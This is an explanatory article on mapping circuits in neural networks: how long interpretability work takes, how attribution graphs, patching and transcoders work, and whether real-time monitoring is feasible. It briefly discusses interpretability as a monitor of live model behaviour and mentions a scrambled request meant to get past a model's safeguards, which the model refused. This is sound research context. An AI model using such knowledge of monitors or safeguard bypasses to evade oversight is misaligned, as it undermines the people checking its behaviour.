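# How long it takes to map a neural network circuit, and whether interpretability can run in real time

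## What a circuit is, and what mapping one involves

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's components and connections that together carry out one identifiable behaviour, such as adding two numbers or completing a sentence with the right city. Mapping a circuit means finding those parts, working out what each one does, and testing that explanation by experiment. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network computes its output. Researchers have done much of the mapping by hand, one behaviour at a time. How quickly a circuit must be mapped depends on how the results will be used. A scientist studying how a model does arithmetic can wait a month for an answer, but an operator who wants to stop a harmful reply before it reaches a user has seconds at most.

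### Inside a transformer

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its smallest units, called neurons, each combine many input numbers into one output. The strengths of the connections between units are the network's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a component outputs when the network processes an input, so activations change with the input.

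As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, a language model starts with random parameters, and a separate algorithm adjusts them slightly after each of trillions of attempts to predict the next word. Large models have billions or trillions of parameters. Researchers can read every parameter and record every activation, far more than neuroscientists can get from a brain, but they cannot use the raw numbers to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt.

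Most language models behind today's AI assistants are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer reads text as tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and produces its answer one token at a time. For each token position, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which it updates through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

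Attention heads move information between positions. A head at one position gives a weight to each position it can draw on and copies over a mixture of their information, in proportion to the weights. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". In a simple model, a head at the second "Aunt" puts its weight on "Sally", because "Sally" followed the first "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally" again. The MLP layer uses a large bank of neurons to transform the information at each position separately.

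Both kinds of component add their output to the residual stream and leave the rest of it in place. If *h* is the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps:

*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*(next layer) = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

After the last layer, the stream therefore equals the initial encoding of the text plus everything the components have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this view central to mechanistic interpretability because it lets a researcher split the computation into contributions from individual components and ask which ones mattered for a given output.

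### Features, superposition and circuits

The obvious way to read a network would be neuron by neuron. This often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they produce high activations for several unrelated concepts. Researchers have therefore looked for features. A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for one concept, whether or not it coincides with a single neuron. In the simplest version of the idea, each feature is a fixed direction *φ* in the space of possible activations, and the activations at any moment are roughly a weighted sum:

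*h* ≈ *α*₁*φ*₁ + *α*₂*φ*₂ + *α*₃*φ*₃ + …

Each weight *α* measures how strongly its feature is present. Barez and colleagues accept a pattern as a feature if it correlates with a concept and if raising or lowering the pattern also changes the behaviour that goes with that concept.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. A space with a thousand dimensions can hold only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more that are nearly at right angles. A network could use these directions to represent features, though the features would interfere with one another somewhat. This would explain polysemantic neurons. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network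 had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

Neurons may also be more useful than this account implies. Researchers often extract features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as these features. So researchers have not settled which units a circuit diagram should contain, and published circuits have used neurons, features and whole attention heads.

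Whatever the units, the diagram has nodes joined by arrows that show which nodes influence which. Some studies look for the components that carry out a task, such as comparing two numbers, across a set of prompts. Others trace how a model arrived at one output on one prompt, which supports a much narrower claim. A count of hours per circuit therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of circuit was mapped.

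### A small example

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. The model answered "Austin". It could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or through a memorised link between the words.

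To find out, they computed an attribution graph for one prompt, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output. They then grouped features with related meanings. Features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" strengthened a group that promotes the name of some capital. Both paths strengthened features that promote the word "Austin". Dallas also had a direct connection to Austin, so the two-step route and the shortcut operated at the same time.

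### Four stages of the work

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for discovering circuits. To count the hours involved, we can divide it into four stages.

**Choosing a behaviour and test prompts.** A researcher picks a behaviour and collects prompts that produce it, usually with a second set that differs in one respect. For example, the counterpart to the Dallas prompt asks about Oakland, so its answer is Sacramento. Sharkey and colleagues warn that researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define and study, so the published results make circuit discovery look easier than it would be for an arbitrary behaviour.

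**Localisation** is the search for the components and connections that the behaviour depends on. The standard tool is patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run and measures the effect on the output. A researcher could record one component's activation on the Oakland prompt, insert it into the Dallas run, and see whether the answer moves from Austin towards Sacramento. If it does, that component carries information about the place. Each test requires another run of the model, so the compute needed grows with the number of components. Faster methods approximate the effects using gradients, which measure how much the output would shift for a tiny change in each activation.

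The next step is **explanation**, in which researchers work out what each located component does and how the components combine. Sharkey and colleagues call this less formulaic than the earlier steps. Researchers rely on intuition to form a hypothesis, design a custom experiment, revise and repeat, and their papers rarely show this process. Programs that automate localisation generally don't do this step. Even labelling one feature takes judgement. For example, a Texas feature in the Dallas graph was active on text about law and government in Texas. The legal aspect had little bearing on the Dallas prompt, but it might be what matters for another.

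The last stage, validation, tests the explanation by changing the network's internals and seeing whether the predicted effect follows. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital-naming features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, the model produced words that were not capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found on the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

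Researchers commonly check a whole circuit for faithfulness (how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the behaviour of the whole network), minimality (whether it contains parts it does not need) and completeness (whether it leaves out parts that matter). Switching parts off can mislead, because removing a part may change little even if that part is important in normal operation. Quanta Magazine describes cases of "emergent self-repair", in which researchers deactivated one part of a model and other components took over its function.

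### What a finished map predicts

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. The Dallas map passes a modest version of this test. It implies that changing the state in the middle of the computation should change the capital at the end, and the capital did change. It also suggests that a question about Oakland will use a similar structure with California in the middle, and the second graph showed that structure.

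A more ambitious hope is that a developer who understood how certain prompts defeat a model's safeguards could anticipate new prompts that would do so before anyone tried them. The most ambitious is to predict that a model contains no mechanism for some dangerous behaviour. A map of one circuit cannot support that prediction, which requires an inventory of all the model's components.

Current maps predict only approximately. For pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues switched off the first, measured the effect on the second, and compared that effect with the influence shown in their graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graphs put all the effects in the right order. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention but much worse many layers after it. A circuit for a whole task can match the model's average performance over a set of prompts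 and still be a poor guide to individual prompts. The average may be enough for scientific research, but monitoring requires judging individual conversations.

### Three clocks

People who call interpretability fast or slow may be talking about expert time, computing time or latency.

Expert time is the number of hours of skilled human work needed to map a circuit. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts it at a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can spot key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture within one to two hours, though validation takes more time. Those figures apply when the method works, and it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

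Computing time is how long the machines take to run one analysis. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models, produces an attribution graph for a user's own prompt in a few seconds. The expert's hours of work start once the graph appears. Before it can produce any graphs, the method needs a replacement model, which is a copy of the network with some parts replaced by more readable ones that imitate them. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that training these parts can take significant cost and effort, though later analyses can reuse them.

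Latency is the delay that a measurement adds while the model is producing its output. A researcher can easily wait three seconds for a graph, but each graph explains only one token, so tracing every token of a 1,000-token reply would add 50 minutes, not counting the time to read the graphs. A probe, a small classifier that reads one property from a network's activations, adds little latency because it needs little computation per token, but assembling the labelled examples to train it may take days.

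### "Real-time" and "at scale"

A reading is real-time if it is available before the model takes its next step or before its answer reaches the user. The next step may be a token or, for a model that operates software, an action such as running a command. An operator who holds each reply until it is complete can use a slower check than one who displays the text as the model generates it.

Speed in this sense does not imply understanding. Sharkey and colleagues discuss monitors that would flag when a model acts for abnormal reasons, even if nobody can describe those reasons. Live use also does not require live mapping. Experts could spend weeks on a circuit in advance and identify a few features to watch, and checking those features during a conversation could still be quick. Producing a new map during the conversation is much harder.

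"At scale" can refer to the size of the model, the length of the text, or the number of behaviours covered. Circuit tracing has advanced furthest on model size. Lindsey and colleagues applied it to a commercial model, using a replacement model with 30 million features. It is far behind on text length, where Anthropic contrasts tracing prompts of tens of words with the thousands of words in modern models' reasoning. Barez and colleagues find the same limit in most current circuit-discovery methods, which explain one chosen token and struggle with behaviour that unfolds over many.

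Coverage of behaviours is patchy because the graphs take the attention weights as given and do not explain them. When Ameisen and colleagues asked a model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to little more than a feature for text that follows "(b)". It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. A probe, by contrast, can run over long texts in large models, but it detects only a concept defined beforehand, and each further concept needs its own labelled data.

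## How much expert time published circuit analyses have taken

Researchers rarely report how long they spent analyzing a circuit. The few first-hand estimates date from 2025 and range from an hour or two for one short prompt to about a day for a small circuit in a model trained to be easy to interpret. Older circuits are said to have taken months. That may well be right, but no first-hand source for the figure has been found for the best-known ones.

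### The early circuits

Circuit research began with image models. Around 2020, a group centred on OpenAI studied curve detectors, neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team examined how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. There is no known first-hand count of the hours spent on either project. Ameisen and colleagues describe early circuit discovery in general as largely manual, with hypotheses and tests designed for each case.

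The record is fuller for GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. The paper attributes this to a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes, which find the names in the sentence, discount the one that appears twice, and copy the one that is left. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, called it "maybe the third example" of a well-understood circuit in a real model when he introduced *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*.

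The team worked backwards from the output. They took each head in turn, replaced its direct contribution with what the head produces on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell. A few heads in the last layers had much larger effects than the rest, so the team designed experiments to find out what those heads did. In one simulated test, three of them put the name they attended to among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team then searched for the heads that influence these three and studied what those heads did.

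Some of the effort went into mistakes. *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, a companion post, describes an early method for switching off a head by replacing its activation with the average over sentences of the same kind. All those sentences repeat a name, so the average still carried the information that some name was repeated, and the heads that detect repetition wrongly looked unimportant. The team later averaged over sentences with three different names. The number of heads in the circuit also differs between versions of the work, with 28 in the workshop abstract and 26 in the paper.

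The companion post doesn't give the total hours, but it does report how long one use of the finished map took. One author spent an hour thinking about prompts that might fool the circuit, and tried repeating the correct name in an extra sentence. With that change, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%.

According to second-hand accounts, circuits like this one took experts months. The nearest first-hand description is in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, where Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) write that several earlier circuits took "considerable effort and intuition". Arthur Conmy had worked on the GPT-2 circuit himself, but the description doesn't include a length of time. He dates his time at Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where the team did the work, to 2022 and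 2023, and the GPT-2 circuit paper appeared in November 2022. If he did his whole share there, it took less than eleven calendar months. That is consistent with "months" but doesn't show how many hours anyone worked.

Redwood Research then ran a month-long programme in the winter of 2022–23, in which a larger group worked in parallel to explain other model behaviours. The organisers apparently thought a month was enough for people with good software and finished examples to copy to do useful work. The planned length is weak evidence of how long it takes to map a circuit, though, since some participants may have finished early and others not at all.

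### Recent estimates

Anthropic's estimates for Claude 3.5 Haiku are the shortest, at a few hours per short prompt, or one to two hours excluding validation. Software trims the attribution graph before the expert reads it, but according to Ameisen and colleagues, a trimmed graph often still contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

The other estimate comes from Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI. His team trained models from scratch with most connections set to zero. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he says circuits in these models are often simple enough to understand fully with "a day's work". Gao says half a dozen neurons and attention channels (the individual numbers that a head handles) are enough to explain a behaviour about as complex as the one studied in GPT-2. The GPT-2 circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, 1,664 in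 total, and leaves the MLP layers unexplained.

Gao's figure of a day is for fully understanding a circuit, whereas the Anthropic researchers' hour or two is for a partial account of one answer. Gao's circuits also passed a somewhat stricter test than the GPT-2 circuit, because his team switched off everything outside the circuit by replacing its activity with averages over the whole range of training text. But his figure applies only to circuits the method has isolated, and he says neurons picked at random from the same models are generally much harder to interpret. He also concedes that the comparison with GPT-2 is awkward, since his team built new models instead of interpreting an existing one, though he guesses that the technique could extend to existing models.

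A puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street provides a far more detailed account of time spent. The firm published a neural network with all its weights and challenged readers to work out what it did. Staff had designed the network by hand, so it had whole-number weights and an exact purpose, which trained networks lack. A university student named Alex soon worked out that the last two layers compared a 16-byte number with a fixed target. He then spent hours looking for readable sub-circuits without success. He simplified the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000 and gave it to a solver, which never finished. A second solver ran for a day and also got stuck.

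After "many days" of little progress, Alex considered what kind of function a puzzle-maker would choose. He noticed that the layer widths repeated in 32 blocks, guessed that the network computed a hash (a scrambled code that is hard to reverse), and identified it as MD5 by comparing outputs. He then spent about two days on an unintended flaw in the network, hoping it would let him reverse the hash, but it did not. He finally solved the puzzle by trying pairs of English words from a longer list than he had used before.

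The table sets out the record. For the GPT-2 circuit and the two older projects, "none found" means that no first-hand figure has surfaced.

| Model | Behaviour | Size of circuit | Team | Time stated | Who states it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | Detecting curves in images | A family of neurons and their inputs | Group centred on OpenAI | None found | – |
| GPT-2 small | Choosing the right name to end a sentence | 26 of 144 attention heads | Five authors | None found; "months" is second-hand | – |
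| Chinchilla | Choosing the letter in a multiple-choice question | A set of attention heads and MLPs | Google DeepMind | None found | – |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | One answer to a prompt of tens of words | Often hundreds of nodes after trimming | Anthropic; 27 authors on the methods paper | A few hours; one to two hours before validation | Anthropic; Lindsey and colleagues |
| Models with most connections set to zero | Simple text behaviours | About half a dozen channels and neurons | OpenAI | Often about a day | Gao |
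| Hand-built puzzle network | Checking an MD5 hash | The whole network | One student | "Many days", including about two on a dead end | Jane Street |

No estimate from 2026 has surfaced for a trained language model, so the two from 2025 are the most recent to go on.

### Who does the work

Five people affiliated with Redwood Research wrote the GPT-2 paper. *Circuit Discovery*, by the university research group Bau Lab, lists them as a first-year student at Harvard, an AI safety researcher, a research engineer, Redwood's chief technology officer, and an assistant professor at Berkeley. The student, Kevin Wang, is the first author. Long training therefore does not seem essential in this field, and an "expert" may be someone who learned the tools recently and has experienced colleagues to consult.

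Anthropic's circuit tracing team was much larger. Ameisen and colleagues list 27 authors, eight of them core contributors, and their contribution statement has separate headings for methodology, infrastructure and tooling, the interactive graph interface, and case studies. Among the authors, Jack Lindsey trained in neuroscience, Joshua Batson in mathematics and Adam Jermyn in astrophysics, while Shan Carter previously made interactive graphics at the *New York Times*. The team also thanks outside readers, including the neuroscientists Larry Abbott and Shaul Druckmann.

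Circuit analysis requires several kinds of expertise. Machine-learning engineers collect activations from every layer of a model and train a replacement model across many processors, where moving data between machines can be the bottleneck. The team uses mathematics to define "influence" so that the effects on a feature add up to its activity. As in neuroscience experiments, researchers suppress or stimulate one part of the system and watch the rest. Interface designers decide how a person can follow one path through thousands of connections, leave it, and find it again later.

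No timed comparison has surfaced to show whether a mixed team maps circuits faster, but a large team with its own engineers and designers probably takes longer to reach its first circuit and less time on each one after that. Redwood Research took a similar approach when it built a software library for intervention experiments, which it says would be "quite error-prone and painful" with other tools. Researchers spend most of the remaining time making judgements. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic ways of grouping related features and found none that covered every case, and they generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones.

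Tools can also benefit people outside the team that made them. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 18 researchers from five organisations, reproduced circuit tracing on smaller, openly available models. They report that users had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia without needing their own computing equipment. Understanding a graph is the step that takes hours, and no one has reported how many of these graphs people went on to understand.

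### Why the figures are hard to compare

The unit of analysis differs between studies. Wang and colleagues looked for a circuit for a whole task, which they sampled with 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. An attribution graph covers a single prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues liken it to a record of one run of a program. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it cannot directly show how the model adds any two numbers. To find the general method, a researcher has to compare graphs from many related prompts. At three hours per graph, one graph for each of the 15 templates in the GPT-2 study would take 45 hours, not including the time to compare them.

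Two teams can also find different circuits for the same behaviour. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, traced how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11, a behaviour an earlier team had already mapped. The Goodfire graph contained features that respond only to a narrow range of years, and one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which seems a poor way to do the task. The Goodfire researchers think their method's bias towards narrow features probably explains much of the difference. If the choice of method changes what counts as the circuit, it will also change how many hours the analysis takes.

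Calendar time is a poor guide to expert time. Suppose a team of five publishes a circuit after three months. If all five worked on it full-time, at 160 hours a month each, the circuit took 2,400 hours. If three of them spent half their time on it and the other two only advised, it took a little over 720 hours.

Then there is the cost of the tools. If a team spends *B* hours building its method and *h* hours on each of *n* circuits, the full cost per circuit is:

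*B*/*n* + *h*

With invented figures of 4,000 hours for *B* (about two years of work for one person) and three hours for *h*, the average time per circuit is 403 hours after ten circuits and seven hours after a thousand. Anthropic's "few hours" and Gao's day both correspond to *h*. Gao's figure excludes the time spent designing and training a new kind of model. An estimate of "months" for an early circuit may well include time spent inventing the method. Wang and colleagues, for instance, had to develop a new form of patching during their analysis.

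Published analyses also rarely report failures. Lindsey and colleagues are an exception, reporting a success rate of about one in four. At that rate, if a success takes three hours and a researcher gives up on each failure after one, each success takes six hours in total. If failures take as long as successes, the total is twelve hours. Alex's account suggests how much work a finished explanation can leave out. A write-up of the solution alone would mention the comparison in the last layers, the hash and the word list, but not the work that took up most of his time.

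It is also unclear when a circuit analysis counts as finished. Wang and colleagues published a circuit that failed their own hardest tests, and they left the MLP layers for future work even though the model could not do the task with all the later MLPs switched off. One of the authors later applied a stricter test and posted the results under the companion post. The explanation accounted for about 50% of the model's usual preference for the correct name when the MLPs were left free to act, and 22% when they were more tightly limited. Results varied widely between prompts in both cases. No one knows how much longer it would have taken to produce an explanation that passed this test.

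The most serious problem for any forecast is that published analyses favour easy behaviours. The GPT-2 team call their work "streetlight interpretability", after the habit of searching where the light is good. They picked their task because it is crisp and follows a clear procedure, and they say it is probably unrepresentative of how hard interpretability is in general. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues listed five behaviours for which earlier work had produced an end-to-end circuit. Two of the five were in tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from a known program, so they knew the right answer in advance.

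Later researchers often return to behaviours that others have already studied. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) includes indirect object identification and arithmetic because researchers have studied both extensively. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the GPT-2 task again, partly because its single-token answers are easy to score and partly because there is existing work to compare with. These are sensible reasons to test a new method on a known case. But a researcher studying a familiar behaviour already knows roughly which heads to look at, which saves hours that a behaviour nobody has mapped would still require.

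### From a short prompt to a long reasoning trace

A rough calculation shows what it would cost to explain by hand all the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Take three hours per 50 words, in line with Anthropic's estimate, and assume that time grows in proportion to length. A text of *n* words then takes:

*T*(*n*) = 3 × *n*/50 hours

For a 5,000-word reasoning trace, this comes to 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks for one person. Ten people could do 30 hours each, but they would still have to fit their parts together. Similarly, Redwood Research expected explanations produced by many people in parallel to be unreliable before it had a common standard of evidence.

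The assumption of proportional growth could be wrong in either direction. A more general version is:

*T*(*n*) = 3 × (*n*/50)^*k*

If *k* = 1, the analysis would take 300 hours, as before. It would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work, if *k* = 2, and 30 hours if *k* = ½. There appear to be no published timings on long texts that would determine *k*.

One reason to expect faster growth is that a feature can receive input from features at any earlier position. Each position has roughly a hundred active features, so a text 100 times as long has 100 times as many nodes and roughly 10,000 times as many possible connections. Trimming removes most of these connections, and reading time should grow more slowly than their number. A second reason is that 300 hours is enough for only 100 single-token graphs, one for every 50 words. At the same three hours per graph, a separate graph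 for each of the 5,000 words would take 15,000 hours, and the later graphs would probably be harder to read because each would cover more text.

Researchers could also save time by concentrating on the few steps of a reasoning trace that decide the answer, since much of the trace is connecting language. Features recur, so a label made for one step can be reused for another. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues describe a procedure that expands only the most influential nodes and stops at a set number. This leaves less to read but omits more of the computation.

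Attribution graphs do not fully explain attention, which a model needs in order to use a result from a thousand words earlier, and more hours of work will not fix this. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues add that in many cases the replacement model misses so much of the computation that tracing fails entirely. If the success rate of one in four held for each 50-word piece of the trace, 300 hours of work would explain about 25 of the 100 pieces, and any of the other 75 might contain the step that determined the answer.

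## How circuit tracing works, and where the hours go

Computers already do a large part of circuit mapping. They can score every connection in a small model, train a more readable copy of a larger one, and draw a diagram of how that copy reached an answer. People still decide what the parts of the diagram mean, which parts belong together, and which experiments would expose a mistake. I found no published breakdown of how much time experts spend on each step, but the papers that introduced the methods show which steps need a person and why.

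### Finding the connections that matter

Patching tests one connection at a time. Conmy and colleagues wrote a program, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), that runs these tests automatically. In one example, they used it to study how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Each sentence has a corrupted version in which the first year ends in 01, so nearly any later number is acceptable. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. For each connection, it substitutes the activation from the corrupted sentence, runs the model, and measures how much the predictions change. If the change is below a threshold the researcher has set, ACDC deletes the connection.

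GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections when the units are attention heads and MLP layers. ACDC kept 68 of them for this task, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Each test takes one run, so a search can take up to 32,000 runs. The number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so a model with ten times as many heads and MLP layers would have about 100 times as many connections to test, and each run would take longer.

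Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It assumes that the output measure *L* changes in a straight line as the activation *e* on a connection changes:

change in *L* ≈ (*e* on the corrupted sentence − *e* on the original) × ∂*L*/∂*e*

In the war example, *L* could be the probability the model gives to numbers above 17 minus the probability it gives to the rest. Two forward passes (ordinary runs of the model) give both values of *e* for every connection, and one backward pass (from the output towards the input) gives every gradient ∂*L*/∂*e*. If a connection carries 2.0 on the original sentence and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated change in *L* is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.4 = −0.6. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this estimate to every connection in a model. For GPT-2 small, three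 passes replace up to 32,000 runs.

The straight-line assumption often fails. Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with the effects they measured by patching each connection in a small model that fills in documentation for Python functions. The estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large as those effects. On one connection they examined closely, the effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its corrupted value, which can't be predicted from the gradient at the starting point.

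The method fails with some output measures. ACDC normally uses KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved. KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and is never negative, so its gradient at that point is zero and the method gives every connection a score of zero.

Even so, the fast method recovered the published circuit better than ACDC on two of three tasks. It only has to rank important connections above unimportant ones, and a rough estimate is often enough for that. On the GPT-2 name task, only six connections outside the published circuit scored beyond ±0.25. On the documentation task, using the estimate to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest worked better than the estimate alone. Later variants improve the estimate, for example by averaging gradients at several points between the two inputs. Barez and colleagues report that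 researchers have adapted one of these variants to single prompts.

Localisation therefore takes little computing time, but a person still has to choose the settings. On two tiny models with known circuits, ACDC did badly when it patched in activations from corrupted inputs and recovered the circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros. Conmy and colleagues could tell which setting was right because they already knew the circuits. On the GPT-2 name task, ACDC also missed heads that push against the correct name when it measured the model's preference for that name. A researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour would have no known circuit to check the results against.

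### Training a more readable copy

An attention head or MLP layer usually does many unrelated jobs, so a list of them is a poor starting point for an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues built their 2025 method on smaller units. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates a model's MLP layers using features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitation of that layer's MLP and all later ones. For the third layer, the calculation is:

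*a*₃ = JumpReLU(*E*₃*x*₃)

*ŷ*₃ = *D*₁₃*a*₁ + *D*₂₃*a*₂ + *D*₃₃*a*₃

Here *x*₃ is the residual stream at that layer, *E*₃ is a table of learned weights, and *a*₃ is the list of feature activations. JumpReLU sets any number below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger numbers unchanged. The imitation of the MLP's output, *ŷ*₃, is the sum of contributions from the features of all three layers, with a separate table of weights *D* for each layer. Training adjusts the weights to bring *ŷ* close to the real output, with a penalty for having many active features.

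Letting features reach across layers makes the diagrams shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a simpler design with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a seven-step path of Copenhagen features that passed the same information along. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. The shorter diagram takes less time to read, but it can hide real steps in the model's computation. In the simpler design, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced one another over several layers. If the original model does this too, the shorter diagram misrepresents how it works.

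The computing time needed to train a transcoder rises quickly with the size of the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder with two million features for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, would take roughly 210 hours to train on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. For the nine-billion-parameter version, with five million features and three times as much training text, they estimate 3,844 hours, or about two and a half days on 64 chips. The 30-million-feature transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained on about 16 billion tokens, so it presumably took far more computing time.

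Memory and storage are also obstacles. Because each layer's features contribute to every later layer, the number of weight tables grows with the square of the number of layers. Anthropic's 18-layer research model, which has 17 MLP layers, requires 153 tables of output weights, compared with 17 in the simpler design. In their August 2025 report on replicating the method at several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues wrote that storing one billion tokens of activations from a one-billion-parameter Llama model takes more than 130 terabytes.

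Teams store so much data because they usually shuffle the tokens before training. Anthropic had found that results were significantly worse without shuffling, but the replication report found that skipping it made training less stable and made little difference to the finished transcoder. If that holds for larger models, smaller groups could avoid much of the storage.

The copy is far from exact. When the largest transcoder, with ten million features, replaced the research model's MLP layers, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The team tested only words that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy words did not inflate the figure.

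### Computing the graph for one prompt

One of the paper's main examples is the unfinished acronym "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The 18-layer research model completes it with the single token "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model has to work out the letters from the words.

The copy agrees with the original only half the time, which makes it a poor basis for explaining this answer, so the researchers correct it for the prompt they are studying. At every layer and position, they add the difference between the real MLP output and the imitation as a fixed amount. They also fix the attention patterns and the rescaling steps at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the researchers forced this match, it isn't evidence that the two reach the answer in the same way.

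With those quantities fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence = (activation of the source feature) × (weight from source to target)

The influences on a feature add up to its total input before the threshold is applied. Software finds them with a backward pass from each active feature, so the computing time grows with the number of active features. The result is a graph whose nodes are prompt tokens, active features, possible outputs and errors, and whose arrows are the influences.

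The acronym graph has three main paths. Features for "Digital" strengthen features that promote acronyms with D as the first letter. Features for "Analytics" do the same for A as the second letter, and features for "Group" for G as the third. Some of these feed features that promote "DA" followed by another letter, and all three paths lead to features that promote "DAG". Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the acronym began with N.

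Error nodes are the first obstacle to a complete explanation. Each one represents the part of an MLP's output that the features failed to reproduce. An error node has arrows going out but none coming in, so a researcher tracing a path back to one can go no further. By the team's measure, the features left about 11.5% of the MLP output unexplained in the research model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku the figure was 21.7%, even with three times as many features in total and more of them active on each token.

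These gaps can accumulate along a path. The model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", and Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on that answer back to words in the prompt. The rest started at error nodes. With the simpler, layer-by-layer transcoders, they could trace only 37%.

Some prompts produce graphs that are very hard to interpret. The team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled letters and random capitals. The model refused, and the graph contained features for refusal. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't see what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. Someone investigating an attempt to bypass a model's safeguards would often face the same kind of text.

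### Pruning, and fitting the graph on a screen

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Software removes most of them. It ignores whether each influence is positive or negative, and rescales the arrows into each node so that their sizes add up to 1. If *A* is the table of these sizes, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is:

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

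The term *A*² covers paths of two steps, *A*³ covers paths of three, and so on. For example, an arrow of strength 0.5 followed by one of 0.4 makes a path of strength 0.2. The software ranks nodes by their total influence on the output and keeps enough of them to account for about 80% of that influence. It then keeps enough arrows to account for about 98% of the influence that remains. The team chose both thresholds by hand and calls them arbitrary.

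With these settings, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of arrows about 500-fold, while the share of the behaviour explained falls by about 20%. The table gives the figures for a second acronym prompt. The completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from parts of the graph that a researcher can still read.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
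|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A researcher has to read more than four times as many nodes to raise the score from 0.70 to 0.87. Acronyms are an easy case, since many graphs still have hundreds of nodes after pruning.

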